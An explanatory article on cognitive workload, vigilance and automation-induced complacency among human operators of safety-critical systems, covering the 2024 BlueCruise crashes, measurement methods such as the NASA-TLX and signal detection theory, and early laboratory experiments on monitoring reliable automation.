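# Cognitive workload and automation-induced complacency in human factors evaluations of safety-critical systems

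## Workload, vigilance and complacency: what the terms mean

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. In aviation, nuclear power, rail, driving and medicine, much of it now concerns automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. The pilot, controller, driver or radiologist usually stays on as the operator, who supervises the automated system and steps in when it fails. Automation can change the operator's mental workload. It can also lead the operator to check the system less than safety requires, which researchers call automation-induced complacency.

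On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at nearly 75 miles an hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio ran into the back of a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers, brakes and accelerates on highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. According to the Associated Press article *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, the Ford's driver had been looking for a charging station, and investigators found no sign that the driver or the system tried to slow down or swerve. Eight days later, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia and killed two people. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named drivers' overreliance on the automation as a contributing factor in both crashes (Skores, 2026,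 *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

Other factors complicate these cases. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and using a phone. In San Antonio, a motorist who avoided the Honda said its taillights were out, though the NTSB had evidence that at least one was lit. A crash alone cannot establish whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time. Ford pointed out that the investigators found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise, which is probably the most instructive fact about these crashes. The system did not handle the situation, as Ford had always warned might happen, and the driver, who was supposed to take over, was looking elsewhere.

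Anyone who evaluates such a function before it goes into service therefore has to find out both whether it lowers the operator's workload and whether the operator still catches its failures, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

### Workload and the limits of watching

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) trace the idea behind this definition to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 1973 described attention as a finite resource that people divide among competing demands. Because workload depends on capacity as well as demand, the same landing can take up much of a student pilot's capacity but very little of an experienced captain's.

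Automation does not always reduce workload. Modern flight decks require less physical, visible work, but they are "highly demanding" of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring, according to *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, a paper in NASA's archive. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another study she cited, manual control was better when there was a single thing to control, and the autopilot was better in a busy cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that aids help most when workload is already high.

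Underload, at the other end of the scale, is workload so low that attention and performance suffer. An evaluator therefore can't count every drop in workload as a gain. A function that relieves an overloaded air traffic controller in the evening rush may leave the same controller with almost nothing to do at three in the morning.

The effect of having almost nothing to do became a military problem in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips as a flight went on, although they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the clock test, in which people watched a pointer move in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within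 half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on teams that must go suddenly from waiting to acting. Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare signals over time on watch the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it, typically with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. It also occurs outside the laboratory. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which lifeguards, including experienced ones, became markedly worse within ten minutes at spotting a drowning swimmer.

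The cause of the decline is less settled. On Kahneman's view, watching uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. On a rival account, a monotonous task makes responding habitual and the mind wanders. The first implies a high workload and the second a low one. Sharpe and Tyndall find gaps in both, because depletion does not explain why the decline starts so quickly or why a short break repairs it, and mindlessness does not explain declines on complex, absorbing tasks. A quiet shift may therefore still be demanding.

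An observer may miss a signal because they have become worse at telling signals from background or because they have become less willing to report one. In many experiments false alarms fall along with correct detections, which indicates that observers have grown more cautious rather than less sensitive, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. According to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, losses of sensitivity seem to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. The decrement does not always occur. In one series of experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed many signals throughout.

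Besides detecting signals, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge described this well under the name "working storage". She wrote that an operator who runs a chemical process by hand keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the plant, not just raw readings, and that this picture takes time to build. Operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a screen at 75 miles an hour has much less time, and covers about 100 metres in the first three seconds.

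### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency entered the field through aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential incident-reporting scheme for pilots and controllers that began in 1976, is usually credited with the first definition: self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Later writers cite the scheme's first quarterly report for this wording, but that report, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), does not contain it. Billings and colleagues did warn that automation in the air and on the ground was creating human factors problems whose consequences people might not fully understand. In one of their examples, radar data processing at Miami failed for five minutes while the controllers' screens went on showing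 an apparently normal picture. The controllers could not have detected the failure by watching the screens alone, however diligently.

The other early definition comes from Earl Wiener, a specialist in cockpit automation, who in 1981 described complacency as a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion. In the paper's title, he asked whether the term was useful for air safety at all. He also observed that experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents, help to cause complacency.

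Both definitions describe a state of mind, which nobody can observe directly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, looked for what most definitions had in common and arrived at something that an experimenter can work with:

1. An operator is monitoring an automated system.
2. The operator monitors it less often than some standard requires.
3. Performance suffers in a way that others can observe, usually because the operator misses a failure or notices it late.

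The San Antonio driver meets all the conditions, since he or she was supposed to be supervising BlueCruise, was looking for a charging station, and did not brake. A driver who does the same on an empty road and gets home safely meets only the first two. The definition also depends on the "standard", because someone has to decide how often an operator should check the machine. Researchers disagree about whether checking a reliable machine less is the operator's fault. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, attribute it to poor design in some cases. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, also describes critics who regard complacency as a folk concept.

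Complacency and the vigilance decrement also appear under different conditions. Mackworth observed the decrement in people who had a single monotonous task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator may therefore miss a fault because they have too little to do or too much.

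Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information and one's own weighing of it. The two differ mostly in the operator's job. Complacency concerns monitoring a machine that is doing a task, as when a shopper stops checking receipts because the till has always been right and misses a double charge. Automation bias concerns making a decision with a machine's advice, and it leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and leaves it because the spelling checker didn't underline it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as when the checker flags a correct but unusual surname and the writer accepts the replacement.

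The line between automation bias and complacency is not sharp. A writer who overlooks "form" typed for "from" because the spellchecker did not flag it has also stopped proofreading, and could just as well count as complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both. That seems right, but it means two research teams can give the same behaviour different names.

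### How much automation

To compare results across machines as different as BlueCruise, which steers and brakes, and a spelling checker, which only underlines, researchers need a way to state how much of a task the machine has taken over. An older scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, had a single range of ten levels, from the human doing everything to the computer acting on its own. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the task into four stages instead: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each stage, the machine's part can range from nothing to everything. For a car closing on a slower vehicle, the stages might look like this.

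| Stage | Machine has little authority | Machine has much authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Shows the whole camera picture | Picks out some objects and hides the rest |
| Analysing it | Displays the distance to the vehicle ahead | Predicts a collision and raises an alarm |
| Choosing an action | Suggests slowing down or changing lane | Settles on one of them |
| Carrying it out | Adds force when the driver presses the brake | Brakes by itself |

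The degree of automation combines the two dimensions. It is higher when the machine reaches a later stage or has more authority at a given stage. This measure can rank systems, but it cannot show that one is twice as automated as another. The ranking is uncertain when one system has great authority over analysis but none over action, and the other only suggests what to do. It is clear when one system does everything the other does and more, so experimenters who want a clean comparison tend to build their conditions that way.

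The stages matter for complacency because they determine what the operator still has to check. When an alarm predicts a collision, the driver still has to look up, judge and brake, and can recognize a false alarm at once. When the car also decides what to do and brakes, the driver acts only if something goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge saw the difficulty in this arrangement long before the four stages were proposed. Her 1983 paper is a five-page argument, mostly about chemical and other process plants, and reports no experiment of her own. The argument has the following steps.

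1. Designers think of the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can. The operator keeps the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate", and nobody has designed those to make up a sensible job.
2. What remains comes down to two duties: monitoring the automatic system, and either taking over or calling someone more experienced when it misbehaves.
3. People are bad at monitoring. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The owners also installed the machine because it decides faster and on more information than a person, so the person has no means of verifying its decisions in real time.
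4. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. The finer points of manual control go first, and knowledge of the plant becomes harder to recall. The supervisor also lacks the up-to-date picture that someone controlling by hand would have.
5. Take-over comes at a bad moment. Something has already gone wrong and the remedy is probably unusual, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and less loaded than average, and is likely to be neither.

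Hence her conclusion that automation, by removing the easy parts of a job, can make the difficult parts harder.

The third step claims too much. Mackworth's observers lost about a tenth of their accuracy in half an hour, so effective attention was still possible, and the experiments with many sources found little decline over several hours. Her remedy for poor monitoring was an automatic alarm, but she recognized that somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and that operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. That last claim describes complacency without naming it, and it does not depend on the half-hour figure. The checking problem also remains, though it is less serious where an outcome is easy to see. For example, a driver may not know how BlueCruise reaches its decisions but can still see a parked car.

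The fourth step looks stronger. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, an evaluation with today's veteran operators will make a new system look safer than it will be in twenty years. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift or, where that was unrealistic, giving them practice on a simulator. She knew of one plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless management was present.

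She did not think a human take-over could deal with failures that develop within seconds. The response had to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers could not achieve that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where a human take-over is feasible, her reasoning implies that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

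## How workload, vigilance and complacency are measured

Researchers usually measure mental workload by asking operators to rate it, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In the 1980s Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, collected ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, from simple cognitive tasks to aircraft simulations, and kept six dimensions. The index is now also used far outside aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly a tenth of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, the main meeting on human-computer interaction, used it.

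### Scoring the NASA Task Load Index

The full procedure goes as follows.

1. The operator rates the task on each dimension from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. Higher always means more workload, so the performance scale runs from good (0) to poor (100).
2. The operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a dimension wins is its weight.
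3. The evaluator multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15.

An air traffic controller might answer like this after a busy half hour.

| Dimension | What the controller rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | Thinking and perceiving | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
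| Performance | Success, from good to poor | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the work was | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress and annoyance | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The products add up to 870, and dividing by 15 gives a weighted score of 58. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, called the raw TLX, which is 45 here. About half of the 13-point gap comes from physical demand, which has a weight of one sixth in the raw score and zero in the weighted score.

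The weights were meant to adapt the score to each person's idea of workload, but they do so crudely. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that no dimension can count for more than a third of the total, and that anyone who chooses consistently gives one dimension a weight of zero. The controller above could have rated physical demand at 100 and still scored 58. People may also rush the paired choices. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload* (2026), a simulated-flight experiment, participants gave all six ratings and made all 15 choices in about 30 seconds, or less than 1.5 seconds each on average.

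*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) argues for keeping the weights, because the dimension that dominates one person's workload may hardly matter to another. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, concluded that "it seems you can take your pick" between the weighted and raw versions. Her survey of 550 studies found 29 that had compared the two, and the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

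Newer evidence from a safety-critical job supports her view. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots. A plain average of five dimensions, leaving out physical demand, ranked the missions in almost the same order as the full weighted index (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). The shorter version would save pilots time, but the study compares an index with a part of itself, so it can't show that either one measures workload.

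### Objections to the index and replies

The more serious criticism is that it is unclear what the score means. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. They also checked 75 CHI papers and found 22 terms for what the NASA-TLX was supposed to measure, including difficulty and effort.

In one experiment, participants typed sentences with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn, moving on every second for one group and every half second for the other. The fast version was clearly harder, since people needed about 11.8 steps per character instead of 5.6. Yet the average raw score was 48 for the fast version and 52 for the slow one, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

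This result probably overstates the problem for cockpit or control-room evaluations. Each participant rated only one speed, so nobody who gave the hard version a 48 had tried the easy one. Hart had warned that raters adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks they meet, and advised evaluators to give raters reference experiences. Only 100 of the 188 people who started the experiment finished it, and those who found it hardest may have been more likely to leave. Evaluators have a better chance of seeing a difference if the same pilots fly with and without a new function.

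Another objection is to the arithmetic. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, concluded that one person's ratings on a dimension generally show only an order, while a group's ratings can usually be treated as a scale with equal steps. Suppose someone rates task A at 70 for mental demand and 20 for effort, and task B at 50 for both. Task B has the higher average, 50 against 45. But if the ratings show only order, the 70 could equally be a 90, and task A would then have the higher average, 55 against 50. Bolton and colleagues call both ways of combining the dimensions meaningless in this sense and recommend analysing the six ratings separately.

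Defenders have given somewhat inconsistent answers. When users complained that the six ratings often rise and fall together, Hart replied that this just shows they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. On that view, dropping one rating makes little difference. *Subjective Workload and Cognitive Failure Among Emergency Nurses* (2026) instead treats the dimensions as distinct components that together make up workload, much as rent and food make up the cost of living. Adding them is then reasonable even if they move independently, but dropping one changes what is measured.

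Another defence of the NASA-TLX drops the claim that the score reflects anything inside the operator. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, argued that constructs such as workload aim to predict. This position is reasonable and makes the argument over definitions less urgent, but it requires the index to predict something. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, replied that ratings need to be used alongside other measures. For example, an operator may maintain performance by trying harder, in which case the good performance lowers the total score while the extra effort raises it.

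Neither side offers much support for a fixed limit. Hart thought the field was a long way from a "redline" above which workload is too high, but evaluators set limits anyway. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* (2026) classed nurses who scored 65 or more as at high risk, because 65 was roughly the average for nurses in earlier studies. This is an odd threshold, since about half of an ordinary group will usually score above the average. Small changes are hard to interpret too. A trial protocol, *Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care*, gives 15.8 to 24.3 points as the smallest change that counts on the German raw version. The choice between raw and weighted scoring changed the controller's result by 13 points.

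### Measuring workload during the task

A rating given after a task also doesn't show how workload changed during it. Twenty minutes with one frantic minute may get the same score as twenty minutes of steady work, and Babaei and colleagues note that nobody knows how much peak, average and total workload each influence the rating.

The Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a scale from British air traffic control, deals with this by repeating one question. Every couple of minutes, a light or sound prompts the controller to press one of five buttons, from 1 for under-used to 5 for excessive workload. The evaluator can then compare the ratings with the traffic record over time. When Andrew Tattersall and Penelope Foord tested the scale in 1996, its ratings agreed fairly well with other workload measures, but people became worse at a tracking task whenever they had to answer. Controllers also have the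 least attention to spare when workload peaks, so the most important ratings are the most likely to be missing. People miss reports even when they aren't busy. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who struggled to fill in short reports regularly during a two-week experiment in a mock lunar base.

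A secondary task measures workload without asking operators for their opinion. The operator responds to a simple signal while doing the main job, and slow or missing responses indicate that the main job has used up the operator's spare capacity. For driving, the international standard ISO 17488 specifies a detection response task. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on or a device on the driver's skin vibrates, and the driver presses a button attached to one finger. The evaluator records the response time and the share of signals that got a response.

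The choice between a light and a vibration as the signal matters because, according to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, tasks interfere more when they use the same sense. A driver reading a map while watching for a light must use their eyes for both tasks. If the signal is a vibration, a slower response is more likely to reflect mental demand than visual demand.

In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) explain the appeal of measuring workload by response times to a repeated signal. Response times may rise while performance on the main task is still steady. They also have a true zero, so 600 milliseconds is twice 300, though that doesn't mean workload has doubled. The method is poorly suited to studying underload, because a signal every three to five seconds, or 12 to 20 a minute, gives a bored supervisor something to do.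 A driver who would fall asleep in an automated car in ordinary use may stay awake in the experiment.

### Separating poor detection from caution

Vigilance is easier to measure than workload because the evaluator knows when the signals occurred. But a fall in the percentage detected could mean that observers have become less sensitive to signals or more cautious about reporting them. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that each event produces some evidence in the observer's mind, that signals produce more on average, and that the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold.

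Let H be the share of signals that the observer reports and F the share of non-signals. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When a security officer watches X-ray images for two hours, sensitivity is how well the officer can tell signals from background, and a higher criterion means the officer is more reluctant to report a signal.

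| | Start of the watch | End of the watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.9 | 0.25 + 2.33 = 2.6 |
| Criterion (c) | −½ (1.28 − 1.64) = 0.2 | −½ (0.25 − 2.33) = 1.0 |

The officer now misses four times as many weapons, but sensitivity has hardly changed. The change in sensitivity alone would have lowered the hit rate from 90 to about 87 percent, while the change in criterion alone would have lowered it to about 67 percent. Most of the drop therefore comes from the officer's greater reluctance to report a weapon. Sharper images would do little for this officer, but requiring a second look at every doubtful bag might help a lot.

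Estimating an observer's sensitivity requires many events. With ten signals in a watch, a single miss changes the hit rate by ten percentage points, and an observer with no false alarms has an infinite z-score unless the analyst applies a correction. In continuous monitoring, the false-alarm rate is also hard to calculate because an empty radar screen has no definite number of non-signals. When a usually reliable machine fails once in a session, the evaluator has only one hit or one miss per person and can't estimate anyone's sensitivity.

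### Freezing the simulation

Evaluators most often measure situation awareness by stopping the simulator and asking the operator questions. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known version. At a moment the operator can't predict, the simulation freezes and the displays go blank. The operator answers questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would have happened next, and the evaluator checks the answers against the simulator's record.

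*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) describes an experiment in which 31 people worked on a NASA aircraft simulation. They watched dials, handled radio calls, kept fuel tanks level and took over from an autopilot when it failed. The experimenters paused the 24-minute session 12 times, every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. A question might be whether a certain pump was on, whether a tank's level was rising (which requires knowing how several pumps combine), or whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

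Each set of 18 questions contained six of each kind, and the average score over all the groups of six was 4.87. Guessing alone would average 3, so if participants guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 62 percent of the answers.

Operators can't pretend to know the answers to a freeze probe, but pausing the task causes problems. Researchers can't freeze a real flight, and in a simulator people learn from the questions what to remember. Smith and colleagues also paid for correct answers, which makes sense if the aim is a wide range of scores but may make people watch more carefully than they would at work. Blanking the screen makes the probe partly a memory test. A pilot who knows where to find the fuel reading, and looks when it matters, may fail the question and still fly well.

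### Heart, eye and brain measures

Sensors could provide a continuous record without asking the operator questions. Under mental load, the heart tends to beat more regularly, so heart rate variability falls, and the pupils tend to widen. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG), and analysts measure the strength of its slow and fast rhythms. Rail operators have tried using sensors to detect tired drivers. Sensors disturb the operator mostly in physical ways. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the wet electrodes often took the longest of all the sensors to fit, and they work poorly on someone who moves about.

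How well such signals predict depends a great deal on what is being predicted. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work that estimated workload with better than 90 percent accuracy from several signals at once. Smith and colleagues took on the harder problem of predicting the freeze-probe scores on a continuous scale. They judged their models by Q², the share of the variation in unseen scores that a model predicts, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model that could draw on all six kinds of sensor reached 0.36 for total situation awareness and 0.00 for comprehension. When they combined separate predictions from each sensor, the figures rose to 0.41 and 0.29. Using only EEG and eye tracking gave the best result for total situation awareness, 0.48.

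These signals are real, because none of 50 models built on shuffled scores did as well. But the models were trained on other data from every participant they were tested on. Smith and colleagues also averaged each score with its neighbours, so a score held back for testing could share data with scores used for training. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would work for a new operator on their first day with the sensors, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough yet for operational use.

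Conklin and colleagues consider body sensors unacceptable on a submarine's watch, so they propose estimating the crew's workload from the vessel's own records. For instance, more than 15 tracked contacts would count as high load, and running deep would count as low. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The method would not disturb the crew, but it estimates only what the situation demands, so a technician on a deep, quiet transit would get the same low reading whether awake or asleep.

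### Why the measures disagree

Matthews and colleagues collected evidence that the results from these instruments often do not rise and fall together, as they would if all the instruments measured one thing. In one of their studies, ratings and the readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four simulator studies, in settings such as nuclear plant control and the operation of unmanned vehicles, harder conditions always raised the ratings and at least one physiological measure, but which measure rose differed between settings. Heart rate variability, which is supposed to fall under load, sometimes rose.

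Ratings did not track performance well either. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX scores with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, and higher workload was linked to worse performance, as expected, on only four. In a 12-minute vigilance task with 342 people, the overall score had no relation to sensitivity (a correlation of −0.01). People who rated their own performance as poor tended to be less sensitive (−0.42), so they had some idea how they were doing, but the overall score lost that information by combining it with the other five ratings. This is a good practical reason to report the dimensions separately.

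Workload measures can disagree partly because they capture different parts of the same process. The task makes demands, the operator decides how much effort to put in, the body responds, and the work is done well or badly. For example, two pilots might fly through the same turbulence. One tries to hold the altitude exactly, reports a high workload and responds slowly to a secondary signal. The other lets the altitude vary within limits, reports a moderate workload and responds quickly. Both sets of results are correct. On a very easy task, performance stays near perfect whether workload is low or moderate, and on an impossible task it stays bad.

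People who notice that they are doing badly may also rate the workload higher for that reason. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from comparing different people, whose hearts differ and who interpret a rating of 60 differently. Matthews and colleagues think the measures may agree better when researchers follow the same person across conditions. But they do not think measurement error explains all the disagreement, and they suggest treating ratings as people's perceptions of themselves, only loosely tied to brain activity.

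A fall in reported workload after automation is introduced is hard to interpret. The new system may have relieved the operator of tedious work, leaving attention free for supervision, or the operator may have stopped supervising. The NASA-TLX does little to distinguish these cases. In the wording that Babaei and colleagues reproduce, the low end of its frustration scale is "secure, gratified, content, relaxed and complacent", so a complacent operator who answers honestly lowers the score. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* (2026), a test of infusion pumps with critical care nurses, uses newer wording that omits "complacent", but a contented nurse would still score low.

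Hart noted that apparently undemanding vigilance tasks can produce very high workload ratings. Because careful watching is hard work, a low rating from someone who is supposed to be watching closely may mean that they aren't, although a well-designed display can also make monitoring easy. Response times may not reveal the difference either. A driver who is admiring the scenery may respond to a vibration as quickly as one who is watching the road, because both have spare capacity. The evaluator therefore also has to find out what people were paying attention to.

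### Inferring complacency from behaviour

On Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, a full measurement of complacency needs the operator's checks, the standard for them and the consequences for performance.

The consequences of complacency are the easiest to record. The experimenter makes the automation fail and notes whether and how quickly the operator detects the failure. For comparison, the same people or a similar group do the task by hand. If they catch 80 percent of the faults by hand and 40 percent with automation, the faults were visible enough to catch. The comparison doesn't show why operators missed them. They may not have looked, or they may have looked and failed to notice.

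An eye tracker helps show why an operator missed a fault. It records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and the evaluator counts how often the operator looks at the instruments that would reveal the fault. If the operator never fixated on the failed gauge, they did not check it. An operator who fixated on the gauge but still missed the fault may have been thinking of something else, which an eye tracker can't record. Researchers have used eye trackers with both professional air traffic controllers and students.

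In studies of decision aids, experimenters can record how thoroughly participants check the aid's diagnosis. The computer hides the raw data, such as temperatures and pressures, behind buttons and logs which ones the participant opens before accepting the diagnosis. If confirming a leak requires four readings and the participant opens only one, the check was incomplete even if the diagnosis was right. Experimenters can therefore measure checking on every trial, not only when the aid fails. However, opening a reading is more deliberate than glancing at a dial, and this alone may lead people to check less.

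Standards for how often operators should check an automated system are harder to set. If a tank takes at least a minute to go from normal to dangerous, an operator who looks every 50 seconds is checking enough, and missing an unforeseen kind of sensor fault shouldn't be attributed to complacency. Looking only every five minutes is too little, even if nothing goes wrong all year. Real systems rarely have such a clear limit, so many experimenters use manual performance as the standard instead. This is practical but strict, because automation is meant to let people look less often.

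Trust questionnaires are much easier to administer than measures of how operators check automation, and many evaluators use them. On the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published in 1993, people rate how far they agree with statements about everyday automation such as cash machines and automated medical devices. But trust is a poor measure of whether people check the automation. A pilot may trust an autopilot completely and still scan the instruments, out of habit or because the procedure requires it. An overloaded controller may distrust an alarm system but lack the time to check it. High trust can also be correct. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who rates it as highly reliable is correct, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether that operator will catch the one error.

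## Laboratory experiments on monitoring a reliable machine

NASA's incident-reporting scheme had been classifying incidents as complacency for years before anyone showed in a laboratory that automation makes people worse at catching faults. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) made an early, unsuccessful attempt to show this in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They predicted that people with a computer aid would come to depend on it and would miss more of the air traffic conflicts it overlooked than people working without one. They worked for the FAA, which was planning such aids and expected them to gradually turn controllers into monitors.

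Thackray and Touchstone had 40 students each monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, labeled with their altitudes and speeds, moved along two flight paths. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which they could find only by constantly comparing labels. They also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easier to notice. Half of the students had an aid that displayed an alert when two aircraft shared an altitude. The researchers told these students that the aid would miss a few cases and that catching those was an important part of the job. The aid missed 2 of the 24 cases, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

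When the aid worked, students found the pair and pressed the button an average of 6.6 seconds after an alert, while students without the aid took 19.8 seconds to notice such a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. The expected rise in missed conflicts did not appear. Aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid overlooked (two for each of 20 students), and unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. All the misses in both groups came in the last half hour. The aid didn't lower reported workload. Both groups rated the task as moderately difficult and finished more tired and much more bored than they had started.

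The margin of error on a comparison this small is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect but probably not a large one. Thackray and Touchstone suspected that the students tried hard because the instructions had made them the backup, and they warned against generalizing from two hours in a laboratory to systems that rarely fail. They also did not vary the amount of other work, since all the students watched one screen and had no other task.

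### Adding other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, supplied the other work. They tested 40 people in two experiments on a computer flight simulation, and described the results as the first empirical evidence of what complacency does to performance. An earlier report from the same laboratory, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, sets out the method of the main experiment, in which 24 adults did three tasks at once:

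- **Tracking.** The participant used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- **Fuel management.** The participant kept two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and a pump occasionally stopped working for a minute.
- **System monitoring.** Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, and the participant pressed a key when a pointer moved out of its normal range.

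Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared itself.

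In one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (88 percent) for half the group and 9 (56 percent) for the other half. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the lower figure as 52 percent.) In the other group, reliability switched between 88 and 56 percent every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters turned the automation off for the last two blocks.

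Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that this attitude hardens if the device always behaves the same way. Automation with constant reliability should therefore make people more complacent than automation whose reliability keeps changing. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the constant-reliability group did significantly worse, as predicted. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people caught 82 percent of the computer's failures when its reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant.

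The 1992 report also addresses several other explanations for the gap between the groups. Both groups had been similarly good at spotting faults by hand in training, so the variable group had not drawn better people. It was not sacrificing speed for accuracy or neglecting the other tasks, since the groups had the same response times and did equally well on tracking and fuel management. The number of failures could not explain the gap either. People with constant 56 percent reliability faced seven failures every ten minutes, compared with two for those with constant 88 percent, but the two subgroups performed about the same.

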